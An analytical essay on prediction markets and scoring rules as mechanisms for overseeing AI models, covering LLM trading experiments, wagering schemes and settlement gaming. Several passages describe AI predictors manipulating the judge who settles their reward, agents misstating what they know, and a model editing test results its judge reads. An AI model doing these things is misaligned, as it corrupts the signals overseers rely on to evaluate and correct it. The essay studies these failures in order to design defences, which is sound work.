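Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that are true. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely claims from unlikely ones. If 40 per cent of a set of claims are true, a forecaster who always says 0.40 is perfectly calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.24. Another forecaster, who gives half the claims 0.60 and the other half 0.20 and is right about both frequencies, is equally well calibrated but has an average penalty of 0.20. A supervisor needs both calibration and resolution, and none of the comparisons with polls and professionals measures them separately.

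Page and Siemroth (2021) examined 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information. This is discouraging for oversight, because the supervisor wants to learn what only the model knows.

The election and Kalshi comparisons also can't show how much of the accuracy is due to the payoff, because neither includes a group that forecast the same events without a payoff. The payoff may matter mainly because it attracts informed traders. Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) found that these traders were a small minority in field markets that used the LMSR, and that forecasts were more accurate in markets that had them.

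### AI agents that each know part of the answer

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, the economist Spyros Galanis tested whether AI agents can infer from price movements what other traders know. Three agents took turns trading in an LMSR market (b = 100) on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be Yes or No. Each agent knew some of the facts, and together they always knew enough to determine the answer. All the contracts were separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem rational traders should eventually reach the right price.

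Galanis used four levels of difficulty. The table gives the price that a rational, myopic agent would set on each of the first three turns, and the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct answer.

| Level | The answer is Yes if | Rational prices | Four strongest teams, January 2026 | Newer models, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
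| Medium | All three facts are Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three facts are Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two facts are Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

At the first three levels, each agent sees one fact, but at the very hard level, each sees the other two agents' facts and not its own. The answer is Yes only if exactly two facts are Yes. All three are Yes, so the answer is No, but each agent sees two Yeses and can't tell whether its own fact makes a third. The third agent can work it out from the earlier trades. The first agent would have moved the price to 0 if it had seen two Noes, so it must have seen at least one Yes. If the third agent's fact were No, the second agent would have inferred that its own fact was Yes, making exactly two, and moved the price to 1. The second agent left the price at 0.5, so all three facts must be Yes.

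The January markets used eight models, the strongest being Gemini 3 Flash. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the very hard level, the newer models were no more likely to find the answer, but their mistakes were less extreme. Across all the teams in the first round of January markets, 30 per cent of the very hard markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer, compared with 10 per cent in April. The share that ended close to 0.5 rose from 38 to 66 per cent. The newer models would mislead a supervisor less often, but the supervisor would usually learn nothing, even though the traders together had all the facts.

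Every market at a given level had the same facts and therefore the same answer, which makes some of the scores hard to interpret. The weaker teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 at both the hard level, where the answer was Yes, and the very hard level, where it was No. Their apparent success at the hard level may therefore reflect a general lean towards Yes.

The payoff was used to score these agents but not to train them, so it could influence them only through their instructions. The average agent in the first January markets lost 46 pounds, while rational myopic traders would have gained 25. Galanis told some agents to maximise their profit on the current turn and others to maximise it over the whole market, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The theory also predicts no difference for rational traders, but these agents seemed unable to plan. An agent loses nothing by revealing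 its private fact on its last turn, yet the first and second agents did not clearly reveal more on theirs. These results give little idea of how a trader would behave after training that rewarded planning.

In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents which conditions had been associated with profits and accurate prices in earlier markets. Accuracy didn't improve, and the agents withheld or misstated more of what they knew in their public comments, according to the AI model that rated the comments. Galanis ran these markets after the others, using the same model versions, instead of assigning the feedback at random.

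### Learning how much to wager

A payoff did train part of the system in a study from July 2026. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have several models answer the same question. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer and places a wager on its prediction. The operator averages the predictions, giving more weight to models with larger wagers. Once the correct answer is known, each model receives

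wager × (own score − others' score − c × wager)

The score is a variant of the Brier rule and equals 1 minus the squared error for a yes-or-no question. In the main version, the others' score is the average of the other models' scores, weighted by their wagers. The constant c penalizes large wagers.

Suppose a model predicts that it will score 0.3 more than the others, and c is 1/2, as in the experiments. A wager of 0.3 has an expected payout of 0.045, while a wager of 0.6 has an expected payout of zero. In general, the best wager is the predicted advantage divided by 2c, or zero if the model predicts that it will score less than the others.

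Luo and colleagues prove that an honest prediction has the highest expected payout for any nonzero wager, whatever the other models report. As in Hanson's market scoring rule, a model's own report doesn't affect the score that the formula subtracts. Luo and colleagues also prove that the operator's loss is limited, to 0.5 per question with these settings. Both results assume that the answer is observed, and the first also assumes that the models are risk-neutral.

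Luo and colleagues left the language models unchanged and trained a small network attached to each one to set its wagers. The network takes the model's internal state after the question as input and outputs a wager. The best wager can then be calculated from the actual wager and its payout. For example, a model that wagered 0.2 and received 0.04 must have scored 0.3 more than the others, so the best wager was 0.3, and training moves the network's output towards that value. This training requires only the model's own wagers and payouts.

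The table compares the accuracy of the combined answers with that of two alternatives. The first gives every model equal weight. The second uses a central system with access to every model's internal state to learn how much weight to give each model.

| Test | Equal weights | Learned wagers | Central system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research questions, four copies of one model, one copy has the relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
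| The same questions, four different models, one has the relevant abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Medical exam questions, four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The wagers were most useful when one model had information that the others lacked. On general knowledge, the best single model was right 87.2 per cent of the time, so combining the models did not improve on it.

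Luo and colleagues also built a set of artificial forecasting questions on which good evidence makes the correct forecast less certain. One of four copies received the evidence. With equal weights, the combined forecast missed the correct probabilities by 33 percentage points in *total variation distance*, the largest gap between two forecasts' probabilities for any event. Weighting each copy by how confident it sounded increased the gap to 44 points, because the copies without evidence were the most confident. With learned wagers, the gap was 9 points, but with twelve copies it was 24, compared with 8 for the central system.

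Training on payouts therefore changed how much each model wagered, but not what it predicted. Luo and colleagues separately recalibrated one model's predictions and found that its average loss on the medical exam questions fell by about half. So the payout rewards better calibration, but no model in the study learned to calibrate itself from it. All the tests used exam-style or artificial questions rather than real future events.

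### Trading for profit

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents trade on public exchanges, betting on real events. They gave six models 10,000 dollars each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent. On Polymarket, where the models traded for the last four weeks, they lost an average of 1.1 per cent, but they traded much less there and one made no trades. Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models, but only for three days and with simulated money.

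The models had instructions to maximise profit, and each new prompt included their recent results and a summary of their winning and losing patterns, but they were not trained on the results. All six kept losing money on Kalshi in the second half of the experiment. This doesn't show whether the feedback helped, because every model received it.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that profit is a poor measure of accuracy because it also depends on the timing and size of trades. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 made money on 71 per cent of its settled positions but lost 1.85 per cent overall, while GLM-4.7 made money on only 11 per cent and lost 0.09 per cent. Fees also hide small advantages in accuracy. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A trader who buys at that price and correctly gives the claim a probability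 of 0.52 expects to make 2 cents before the fee and 0.25 cents after it.

Arora and Malpani replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026 in a simulation. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, started each event with $1,000 and lost about $111 in total, while a program that traded at random lost $5. But the model traded 25 times as many contracts and lost slightly less on each one (5.3 cents, compared with 6.2 for the random program). Its larger total loss is therefore not evidence that its forecasts were worse than random.

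Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose asking agents for probabilities and comparing their Brier penalties with those of the market price. An agent that says 0.80 when the price is 0.60 beats the market's score by 0.12 if the answer is Yes. They calculate that an average advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 settled predictions to detect reliably, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. In *Prediction Arena*, the six models averaged 117 settled positions each on Kalshi, so even a direct measure of accuracy might not have distinguished a slightly better forecaster from the market. The agent results in the April 2026 version of *Foresight Arena* come from a simulation, so they don't show how real models compare.

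### From observed outcomes to oversight

The most encouraging result for oversight comes from Luo and colleagues, who trained the wagers on general knowledge questions and then used them on a different set, ARC-Challenge. The combined answers were right 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent with equal weights. A developer might likewise train wagers on questions with known answers and then use them where nobody knows the answer. However, both sets contain multiple-choice questions that people can check, and the best single model scored slightly higher on ARC-Challenge, at 90.4 per cent. It is uncertain whether the wagers would still identify the best-informed model on questions too hard for any supervisor.

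Good calibration is also weaker evidence that prices match the truth when a judge's verdict replaces the outcome. If a judge accepts 70 of 100 claims priced at 0.70, and only 40 are true, the prices are perfectly calibrated against the verdicts but have a calibration error of (0.70 − 0.40)², or 0.09, against the truth.

The experiments with copies of one model had more favourable conditions than many oversight problems would. Eight of Galanis's twelve January teams consisted of three copies of one model, but each copy had different facts, all of them true. In the first test by Luo and colleagues, one copy had a document that the others lacked. If every copy makes the same prediction, they all get the same score, and the best wager for each is zero whether the prediction is right or wrong. The wagers therefore can't reveal a shared mistake, though they can help a supervisor choose between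 models that disagree.

None of these experiments included a judge whom traders could persuade. Allowing public comments made no significant difference to accuracy in Galanis's markets, but he had fixed the answer before trading began, so a misleading comment could only affect the other traders. In Hubinger's procedure, the same comment would go to the judge and could change the settlement.

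## Influencing the settlement instead of predicting it

A contract on tomorrow's highest temperature in Paris pays whoever predicts the figure that an official thermometer will record. A trader could try to profit without forecasting well by changing the event (making the day warmer), the evidence (making the thermometer read higher), or the resolver's judgement (persuading whoever settles the contract to accept a different figure). These are all forms of *settlement gaming*, which means earning a payoff by influencing the settlement instead of by reporting accurately. Trading to move the price for some outside benefit is a separate problem, because it doesn't change the settlement.

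People can change many of the events they might bet on, though not the temperature in Paris. Sometimes a forecast changes an event just because others hear it.

### Forecasts that change the event

A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of the US Federal Reserve predicting a recession. Companies respond by building fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. A warning can also prevent what it predicts, and Levmore notes that it is often hard to know which effect will be stronger.

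The proof that an honest report gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example where it does. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast of 90 per cent therefore lowers the risk to 20, while a forecast of 20 per cent leaves it at 90. No forecast matches the resulting risk, but some score better than others. Under Brier's rule, the best forecast is exactly 70 per cent, with an average penalty of 0.13. At 70 per cent the patient gets no extra care, so the forecast with the best score leads to the higher risk of death.

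The market maker in *AI safety via market making* can influence the judge when the trader quotes its predictions. Suppose the judge would otherwise end at 0.40, but averages this view with the price the trader quotes. A market maker that predicts 0.40 is exactly right and has a loss of 0.673. If it predicts 0.18, the judge ends at 0.29. The forecast is wrong by 11 percentage points, yet the loss falls to 0.638 because the judge is closer to certainty. Hubinger calls a predictor that exploits such effects a *Predict-O-Matic*, and one that ignores its own influence, as he wants the market maker to do, a *counterfactual oracle*.

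One commenter imagined a market maker that tells the judge to run out of the room, which would have the same result as Ofer's argument that stops the judge from reading on. Another commenter replied that the judge should see nothing from the market maker until the exchange with the trader has converged.

Ordinary training wouldn't directly reward the lower price in this example, because it treats the judge's final belief as fixed and adjusts the price towards it. The price would end at 0.40. Hudson lists several ways a model could become manipulative anyway. It might learn to search for whichever prediction will score best. Developers might train several models and keep the one with the best score, which here would favour the model that states 0.18. Or a model that learned from historical data, which it could not affect, might behave differently once people act on its predictions.

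### Scoring forecasters against each other

The hospital could ask for two conditional forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without it, and then choose the better option. Each forecast assumes a particular decision, so the hospital's response can no longer make it false. But the forecaster has a reason to lie about the option that the hospital will reject. An honest forecaster puts the risk at 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it, so the hospital provides the care and the average penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, the hospital withholds it. The forecast of 90 per cent then settles with an average penalty of only 0.09, and nobody finds out that the forecast of 95 per cent was false.

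Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best. A rule is *symmetric* if it treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to say which outcomes are good. One solution is to choose between the options at random, as in the decision markets described earlier, but the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care on purpose.

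Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters and to score each one relative to the rest:

forecaster's payoff = own score − average score of the others

If the hospital chooses a more predictable option, every forecaster's score improves by the same amount and the payoffs don't change, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the hospital. Suppose one forecaster claims 95 per cent if the hospital provides extra care, and the other honestly says 20 per cent. The hospital uses only the most favourable forecast for each option, so it provides the care. The liar's average penalty is 0.72 and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the liar's payoff is −0.56. If both had told the same lie, either could have gained 0.56 by switching to the truth.

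Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium under these rules, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option it really prefers. Hudson also proves that no other type of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the forecasters reach an equilibrium. When they disagree, the decision-maker must also follow its rule of ignoring the more pessimistic forecast. With exactly two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works if the decision-maker's preferences are reasonably consistent. Honesty is strictly better only for the option that the decision-maker takes, although a competitor can profit from a very large lie about another option. The options also have to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but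 not about dishes, so a forecast can still influence what the diner orders. A long list of options is manageable because the decision-maker can keep halving it, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and deliberately rewarded them in training for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, a network steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. It predicted the results of those actions well, but its accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Scoring the network relative to a copy of itself prevented this. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network removed manipulation that the network had already learned. It did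 this faster and more completely than training in which predictions had no influence. This is encouraging, especially because competition worked even though the two predictions differed and the theorem requires shared knowledge, but Hudson describes the setting as a toy environment.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to Hubinger's procedure, because nobody picks the judge's belief from a list of options. Suppose a developer trains two market makers and scores each relative to the other, but the trader quotes only one of them. The quoted market maker can still win by exaggerating if the judge's belief moves more than about halfway from the honest price to the quoted price, because the belief then ends up closer to the quoted price than to the rival's.

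### Tampering with the evidence

In April 2026, someone appears to have raised the reading of a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport that Polymarket used to settle contracts on Paris's daily maximum. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that the reading reached 22 degrees Celsius on 6 April, after an afternoon that had averaged 18, and reached 22 again on 15 April. Users who had bet on these readings won 14,000 and 20,000 dollars. No neighbouring station recorded a similar jump, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that total betting on each of the two contracts was more than double the usual amount for that month.

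France's weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. The police were still investigating in late April, when a connection between the bettors and the sensor was strongly suspected but not established. Whatever caused the sensor's reading, the city was no warmer, and someone who had forecast its weather correctly would have lost the bet.

A month earlier, bettors had pressured a journalist to change a report. Polymarket users had wagered millions on whether a missile would hit Israel on 10 March. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had landed in an open area near a suburb of Jerusalem. Early bets had depended on his report, according to The Washington Post, as cited in NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike*. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket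 are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes how bettors threatened his life to make him rewrite it. At least one offered him a share of the profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian was frightened enough to consider revising the report, but he left it unchanged and went to the police.

The attempt failed because one person with no stake in the market refused to give in. Even an independent source can therefore come under pressure once enough money depends on it. The equivalent in AI oversight is a model that can edit the files or test results its judge will read.

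### Swaying the people who decide

Some contracts need interpretation, which gives traders a reason to influence the interpreter. The best-known case is the dispute over whether President Zelenskyy had worn a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that both the initial Yes and the final No, voted for by token holders, drew claims of manipulation. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* reports that critics accused large token holders of forcing a false result. These accusations don't establish manipulation, because the clothes were ambiguous enough for an impartial voter to choose either answer.

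Stronger evidence comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026, which looked at who votes. The Defiant (2026) summarises its findings:

- In most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.
- At least 60 per cent of active voters had links to live Polymarket accounts.
- In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract under dispute.

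By the time of that summary, Polymarket had recorded more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, presents the same analysis as evidence that people who rule on contested bets have often placed those bets themselves.

The 60 per cent figure shows only that the voters also trade on the platform. The one-in-five figure is more relevant, and it may be too low, because voters can trade through accounts that nobody has linked to their voting wallets. A stake gives a voter a motive, but the figures don't show how many votes it changed or whether it led to any wrong verdicts. The concentration of votes may matter more, because a trader who wants to change a verdict needs to win over only a few people.

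### Settlement factorization

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a preprint from July, gives a general rule against these problems. It deals with paid advisers, including AI agents, whose reports influence a decision. Under the rule, a report may influence the decision, since that is the purpose of advice, but it must not influence the *label*, which is the settlement that fixes the adviser's payment. Della Penna calls this separation *settlement factorization*.

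For example, a company wants to migrate an important computer system and asks several AI agents for plans and forecasts. It can use everything they write to choose a plan, but once the work is done, it should pay the chosen agent according to hidden tests, records of the work or a later audit. If it instead asks a language model to judge the work from the agent's report, the agent earns more for the same work by writing a more persuasive report.

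In practice, the separation is rarely complete. The evaluator may see a badly redacted transcript, or may have learned from the agent's earlier outputs. Della Penna therefore asks how much influence a payment scheme can tolerate, and proves that honest reporting remains an equilibrium if

γ > D + 2Lε

The terms have the following meanings.

- γ is the advantage of honesty. It is the smallest amount by which an honest report's expected payment exceeds that of a report with different content, when a clean label settles the payment. A clean label is one that the adviser's report can affect only through the decision.
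- D is the most that the adviser could gain outside the payment by steering the decision, for example by winning a contract.
- L measures how much the payment depends on the label. If payments range from 0 to 1, L is at most 1.
- ε is the leakage, the largest difference between the actual label's probability of any result and the clean label's. If a clean label would be Yes 50 per cent of the time and the actual one is Yes 54 per cent of the time, ε is 0.04.

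(Della Penna's main theorem subtracts D from γ at the start, so D doesn't appear separately there.)

The factor of 2 arises because leakage can hurt the honest report and help the dishonest one. Suppose an adviser earns 1 dollar for correctly predicting the label. With a clean label that is Yes half the time, both predictions earn 50 cents on average. If the evaluator's bias makes it answer Yes 54 per cent of the time, predicting Yes earns 54 cents on average and predicting No earns 46. The difference of 8 cents is 2Lε. The adviser gains by pandering to a bias it didn't cause, so ε covers the evaluator's own bias as well as manipulation. If the evaluator leaned towards Yes only after reading a report that said Yes, the difference would be 4 cents.

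Take γ = 0.10, D = 0.02 and L = 1. The condition becomes 0.10 > 0.02 + 2ε, so ε must stay below 0.04. A sponsor who can't get the leakage that low might try paying more. Multiplying every payment by c multiplies γ and L by c as well, while D stays the same:

0.10c > 0.02 + 2cε, or ε < 0.05 − 0.01/c

| Payments multiplied by | Advantage of honesty | Outside interest | Leakage must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
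| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.02 | 0.0499 |

The ceiling never rises above 0.05, however much the sponsor pays. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's outside interest, but they increase the reward for influencing the evaluator as fast as the reward for honesty. The small improvement from larger payments disappears if the outside interest grows with them, as it would for a supplier whose contract is worth more when the budget is larger.

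The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a scheme that fails it may still produce honest reports. In one of Della Penna's examples, an adviser under Brier's rule can shift the label by ε but gains only ε², or 0.0016 when ε is 0.04. The log score's payments have no lower limit, so L is infinite and the condition cannot hold unless the sponsor caps the score. Hubinger's market maker has a loss of this kind, but restricting its prices to between 0.01 and 0.99 would make L about 4.6.

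Della Penna's result is mathematical, and nobody has yet measured the four quantities in a working system. The preprint proposes experiments, such as gradually revealing a report to its evaluator and recording how the payoff from honesty changes, but gives no results from them.

### Why the market-making procedure is exposed

In Hubinger's procedure, the event being predicted is the judge's final belief, the evidence is the trader's arguments, and the resolver is the judge. A persuasive argument therefore changes all three. The procedure rewards the trader for this, though on Polymarket it would be settlement gaming.

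Della Penna's condition doesn't help with the trader. If a real document and an invented one would each move the price by 0.5, both earn 0.5, so γ is zero. If the invented document would move the price further, γ is negative. The condition then fails even without leakage. Settlement factorization can protect an incentive for honesty that a payment formula already provides, but the trader's reward provides none. Hubinger relies on cross-examination in later rounds to supply that incentive.

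The developer also cannot remove the trader's arguments from the settlement, because the market maker would then learn to predict what the judge believes without hearing any arguments, and the trader would serve no purpose.

The market maker is in a better position, because its price doesn't affect the judge unless the trader quotes it. In the averaging example, lowering the price from 0.40 to 0.18 moved the judge by 0.11. Relative to a judge who reads no quotations, the leakage is at least 0.11, nearly three times the ceiling in the worked case. The developer could forbid quotations, but Hubinger's proof about long lists of numbers depends on them. As a compromise, the developer could let the trader quote a frozen earlier copy of the market maker, whose answers the current one can't change, though the frozen copy's mistakes would still influence the judge.

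### Separating the resolver from the participants

Barring people from judging contracts in which they have a stake is an obvious response to the voting figures, but it is hard to enforce when voters are anonymous and can open more accounts. With language models, a developer can at least choose which model judges, but giving the same model a second prompt isn't enough. Della Penna points out that two calls to one model can share biases and context, and cites research by Panickssery and colleagues which found that models favour text they recognise as their own. A judge from another company should reduce that bias, but it might still make similar mistakes, as the three models that settled Kalshi questions did.

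Adding more sources of evidence helps if they fail independently. After the incidents in Paris, Polymarket switched its contracts to a station at Le Bourget on 19 April. Ta Nea reports that Polymarket didn't announce the change or reverse the payouts, and that critics dismissed the change because the contracts still depended on a single data provider. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the platform in July. Using the middle reading from three stations would protect a contract against tampering at any one of them, but not against tampering with the provider's system.

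Della Penna proves that a label combining several independent parts leaks at most the sum of what the parts leak. In the worked case, three parts that each leak 0.01 would be acceptable, but a fourth would bring the total to the ceiling of 0.04. This bound can fail completely if the parts are not independent. Suppose a label has two Yes-or-No parts, each as random as a fair coin on its own. The second part matches the first if the adviser was honest and differs from it if not. A developer who tests each part separately would find no leakage, even though the two parts together reveal whether the adviser was honest.

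### Labels that exclude the paid report

The most direct remedy is to pay each adviser according to what the others report. Della Penna compares this with paying everybody according to the group's decision and its outcome. In the example, k advisers observe each of the facts behind a decision, and each adviser is right with probability 0.7. One adviser's report changes the group's conclusion about a fact only when the others are evenly split, which is rare in a large group.

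| Advisers per fact | Advantage of honesty if payment depends on the group's decision | Advantage of honesty if payment depends on agreeing with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 21 | at most 0.03 | 0.37 |

With 21 advisers, the label that excludes the paid report provides at least twelve times as strong an incentive. But, as in a self-resolving market, this depends on the advisers making independent errors, and copies of one model may not. Excluding an adviser's own report also does little if one person controls several advisers, because that person can still influence the label through the others' reports. Della Penna acknowledges that settlement factorization solves neither this problem nor collusion.

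The separation also has to cover how the label is prepared. When a later report settles the payment, an adviser shouldn't choose that report or write the summary its author reads. Della Penna suggests dividing the advisers into two groups. One group's reports inform the decision and the other's supply the labels, and then the groups swap roles.

A developer can test for leakage by replacing an adviser's report with a substitute, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the labels change. If a Yes-or-No label is Yes about half the time, the developer needs about 2,450 evaluations with each report to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a leakage of 0.04. This test can prove that leakage exists, but it can't prove that leakage is small when the labels are complex.

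To prove a limit on the leakage, Della Penna uses *differential privacy*, a technique that adds randomness so that changing one person's data can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. If that factor is at most e^δ, the leakage is at most 1 − e^(−δ). The randomness also makes the label less informative. When a correct prediction of a Yes-or-No label pays 1 dollar, reversing the label at random shrinks γ and ε by the same proportion but leaves D unchanged, so a scheme that failed the condition would still fail it. The randomness has to be added where the report enters the evaluation, and Della Penna leaves to future work exactly how much is lost by doing this.

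### Random audits

If an expert can produce a clean label at a higher price, the sponsor can use it on a random share of questions and the ordinary label on the rest. Auditing a share p reduces the leakage from ε to (1 − p)ε. The condition then holds if

p > 1 − (γ − D) / (2Lε)

The sponsor has to audit more than a third of the questions in the worked case with a leakage of 0.06, and 64 per cent with the leakage of 0.11 from the averaging example. If an ordinary label costs 1 dollar and an expert's costs 100, auditing a third of the questions brings the average cost to 34 dollars. Auditing one question in twenty would reduce a leakage of 0.06 only to 0.057, a reduction too small to guarantee anything.

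The sponsor could instead pay only on audited questions, as in the audit scheme described earlier. No payment then depends on the leaky label, so auditing one question in twenty can be enough. At that rate, the expected advantage of honesty falls from 0.10 to 0.005, so payments must be more than four times as large to outweigh an outside interest of 0.02. Audits would cost 5 dollars per question on average, but a model in training would learn from only one question in twenty.

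Della Penna suggests committing in advance to a public source of random numbers, so that the choice of audits doesn't depend on the reports, and warns against fining an adviser whenever the two labels disagree, because they can disagree by chance. Of these remedies, only audits could also detect that the trader has misled the judge. This requires a question that some expert can answer, and the expert must work from the original records rather than the trader's arguments.

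## Thin markets and price manipulation

The price may be wrong even when nobody can influence the settlement. For it to be accurate, somebody must find it worthwhile to trade on what they know, and if a trader distorts the price for some outside benefit, somebody else must find it worthwhile to correct it. Both incentives depend on who pays for the trading.

### Why informed traders need someone to trade against

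Suppose two people think a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each then gets a separate piece of evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. One gets evidence for Yes and now puts the chance at 70 per cent. The other gets evidence for No and puts it at 30 per cent. If the first pays the second 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true, each expects to make 20 cents, judging by their own evidence alone. But the buyer can infer that only someone with evidence for No would sell at that price. That evidence cancels the buyer's own, so the contract is worth 50 cents. The seller can reason in the same way, so neither has anything to gain from the trade.

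Milgrom and Stokey's *no-trade theorem* shows that if traders are rational, start from the same probabilities and have no reason to trade other than their information, new private information gives them no reason to trade with one another. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) cites the theorem to explain why prediction markets need uninformed traders for the informed ones to profit from. Human markets usually have some, because people bet for fun, insure themselves against losses or overrate their own judgement. Copies of one AI model come closer to the theorem's assumptions, so a market among them could have no trades, however much each copy knew.

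The sponsor of an LMSR market solves this by playing the uninformed trader. The formula trades with anyone, and never asks why they want to trade. The sponsor pays for this, but the loss has a limit. With n possible outcomes and equal opening prices, each outcome starts at 1/n. After settlement the sponsor owes b times the difference between the log of the winning outcome's last price and the log of its first. The last price can't exceed 1, so

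maximum loss = b ln 1 − b ln(1/n) = b ln n

With b = 100, that is 69.3 dollars for a yes-or-no question and 230.3 for a question with ten possible answers.

A smaller b reduces the sponsor's risk but makes each trade move the price more. Buying 20 Yes contracts moves the price from 0.50 to 0.55 if b is 100, but only to 0.505 if b is 1,000. When b is small and traders keep disagreeing, the price never stabilizes. Brahma and colleagues cite a description of choosing b as a "black art".

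Brahma and colleagues propose a market maker that learns from trades and adjusts its prices according to how uncertain it is. To compare it with the LMSR, they had the same people trade in two markets at once, one on the horizontal and one on the vertical movement of a point wandering across a screen. The learning market maker had steadier prices and smaller expected losses for the same liquidity, but its losses have no upper limit. They think it would do worse than the LMSR only in extremely adversarial situations, which are the ones that matter most in oversight.

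### What it costs to push a price

Suppose the price in a yes-or-no market with b = 100 is already at the right probability, 0.5. A manipulator who pushes it to 0.8 gains 47.0 dollars on a Yes and loses 91.6 on a No. The honest trader in the earlier example made the same trade, but here the two answers are equally likely, so the manipulator's expected loss is 22.3 dollars.

Anyone who knows the right probability can now push the price back to 0.5. This trader wins 91.6 dollars if the answer is No and loses 47.0 if it is Yes, so the expected profit is also 22.3 dollars. The manipulator's and the trader's results cancel whatever the outcome, so the manipulator has in effect paid the trader to correct the price. The sponsor pays nothing extra and still risks at most 69.3 dollars. If the manipulator pushes the price up again, the next correction earns another 22.3 dollars on average.

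Small pushes cost very little.

| Price pushed from 0.50 to | Expected cost to the manipulator, and reward for correcting it |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | $0.50 |
| 0.65 | $4.70 |
| 0.80 | $22.30 |
| 0.95 | $83.00 |

Now suppose the manipulator gains V dollars outside the market if the price is at r when somebody makes a decision. Write p for the right probability and s for the chance that nobody corrects the price before then. A risk-neutral manipulator profits from the push if

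V × s > b × [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

The right-hand side is the expected cost of the push, which the manipulator pays whether or not the push works. If V is 100 dollars and the target is 0.8, the push is worthwhile when the price has more than a 22 per cent chance of surviving.

A sponsor can deter manipulation by raising b. If the manipulator would gain 1,000 dollars and nobody is likely to correct the price, b has to be at least 4,481, and the sponsor then risks up to 3,106 dollars. Deterrence costs far more when the right probability is close to the point where the decision changes. In the earlier example of an overseer who blocks any action with a 10 per cent chance of harm, lowering the price from 12 to 9 per cent costs the manipulator only 50 cents when b is 100. To deter someone who would gain 1,000 dollars from that, the sponsor would have to risk about 138,000 dollars.

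If the outside benefit rises smoothly with the price, no value of b completely removes the incentive to manipulate, because a very small push costs the trader almost nothing. In an earlier example, a trader who believed 0.8 and received 50 cents from outside for every percentage point did best by reporting 0.86. Raising b tenfold to 1,000 would lower the best report to about 0.808, which cuts the distortion from 6 percentage points to less than 1 but also raises the sponsor's maximum loss tenfold.

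### When the other traders know about the interest

A distorted price misleads people less if they know who distorted it and why. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) analyses an LMSR market that health officials use to decide how many flu vaccines to buy. A vaccine maker trades first and earns more if the final price predicts a severe flu season. A second trader, who has other information and no outside interest, trades last.

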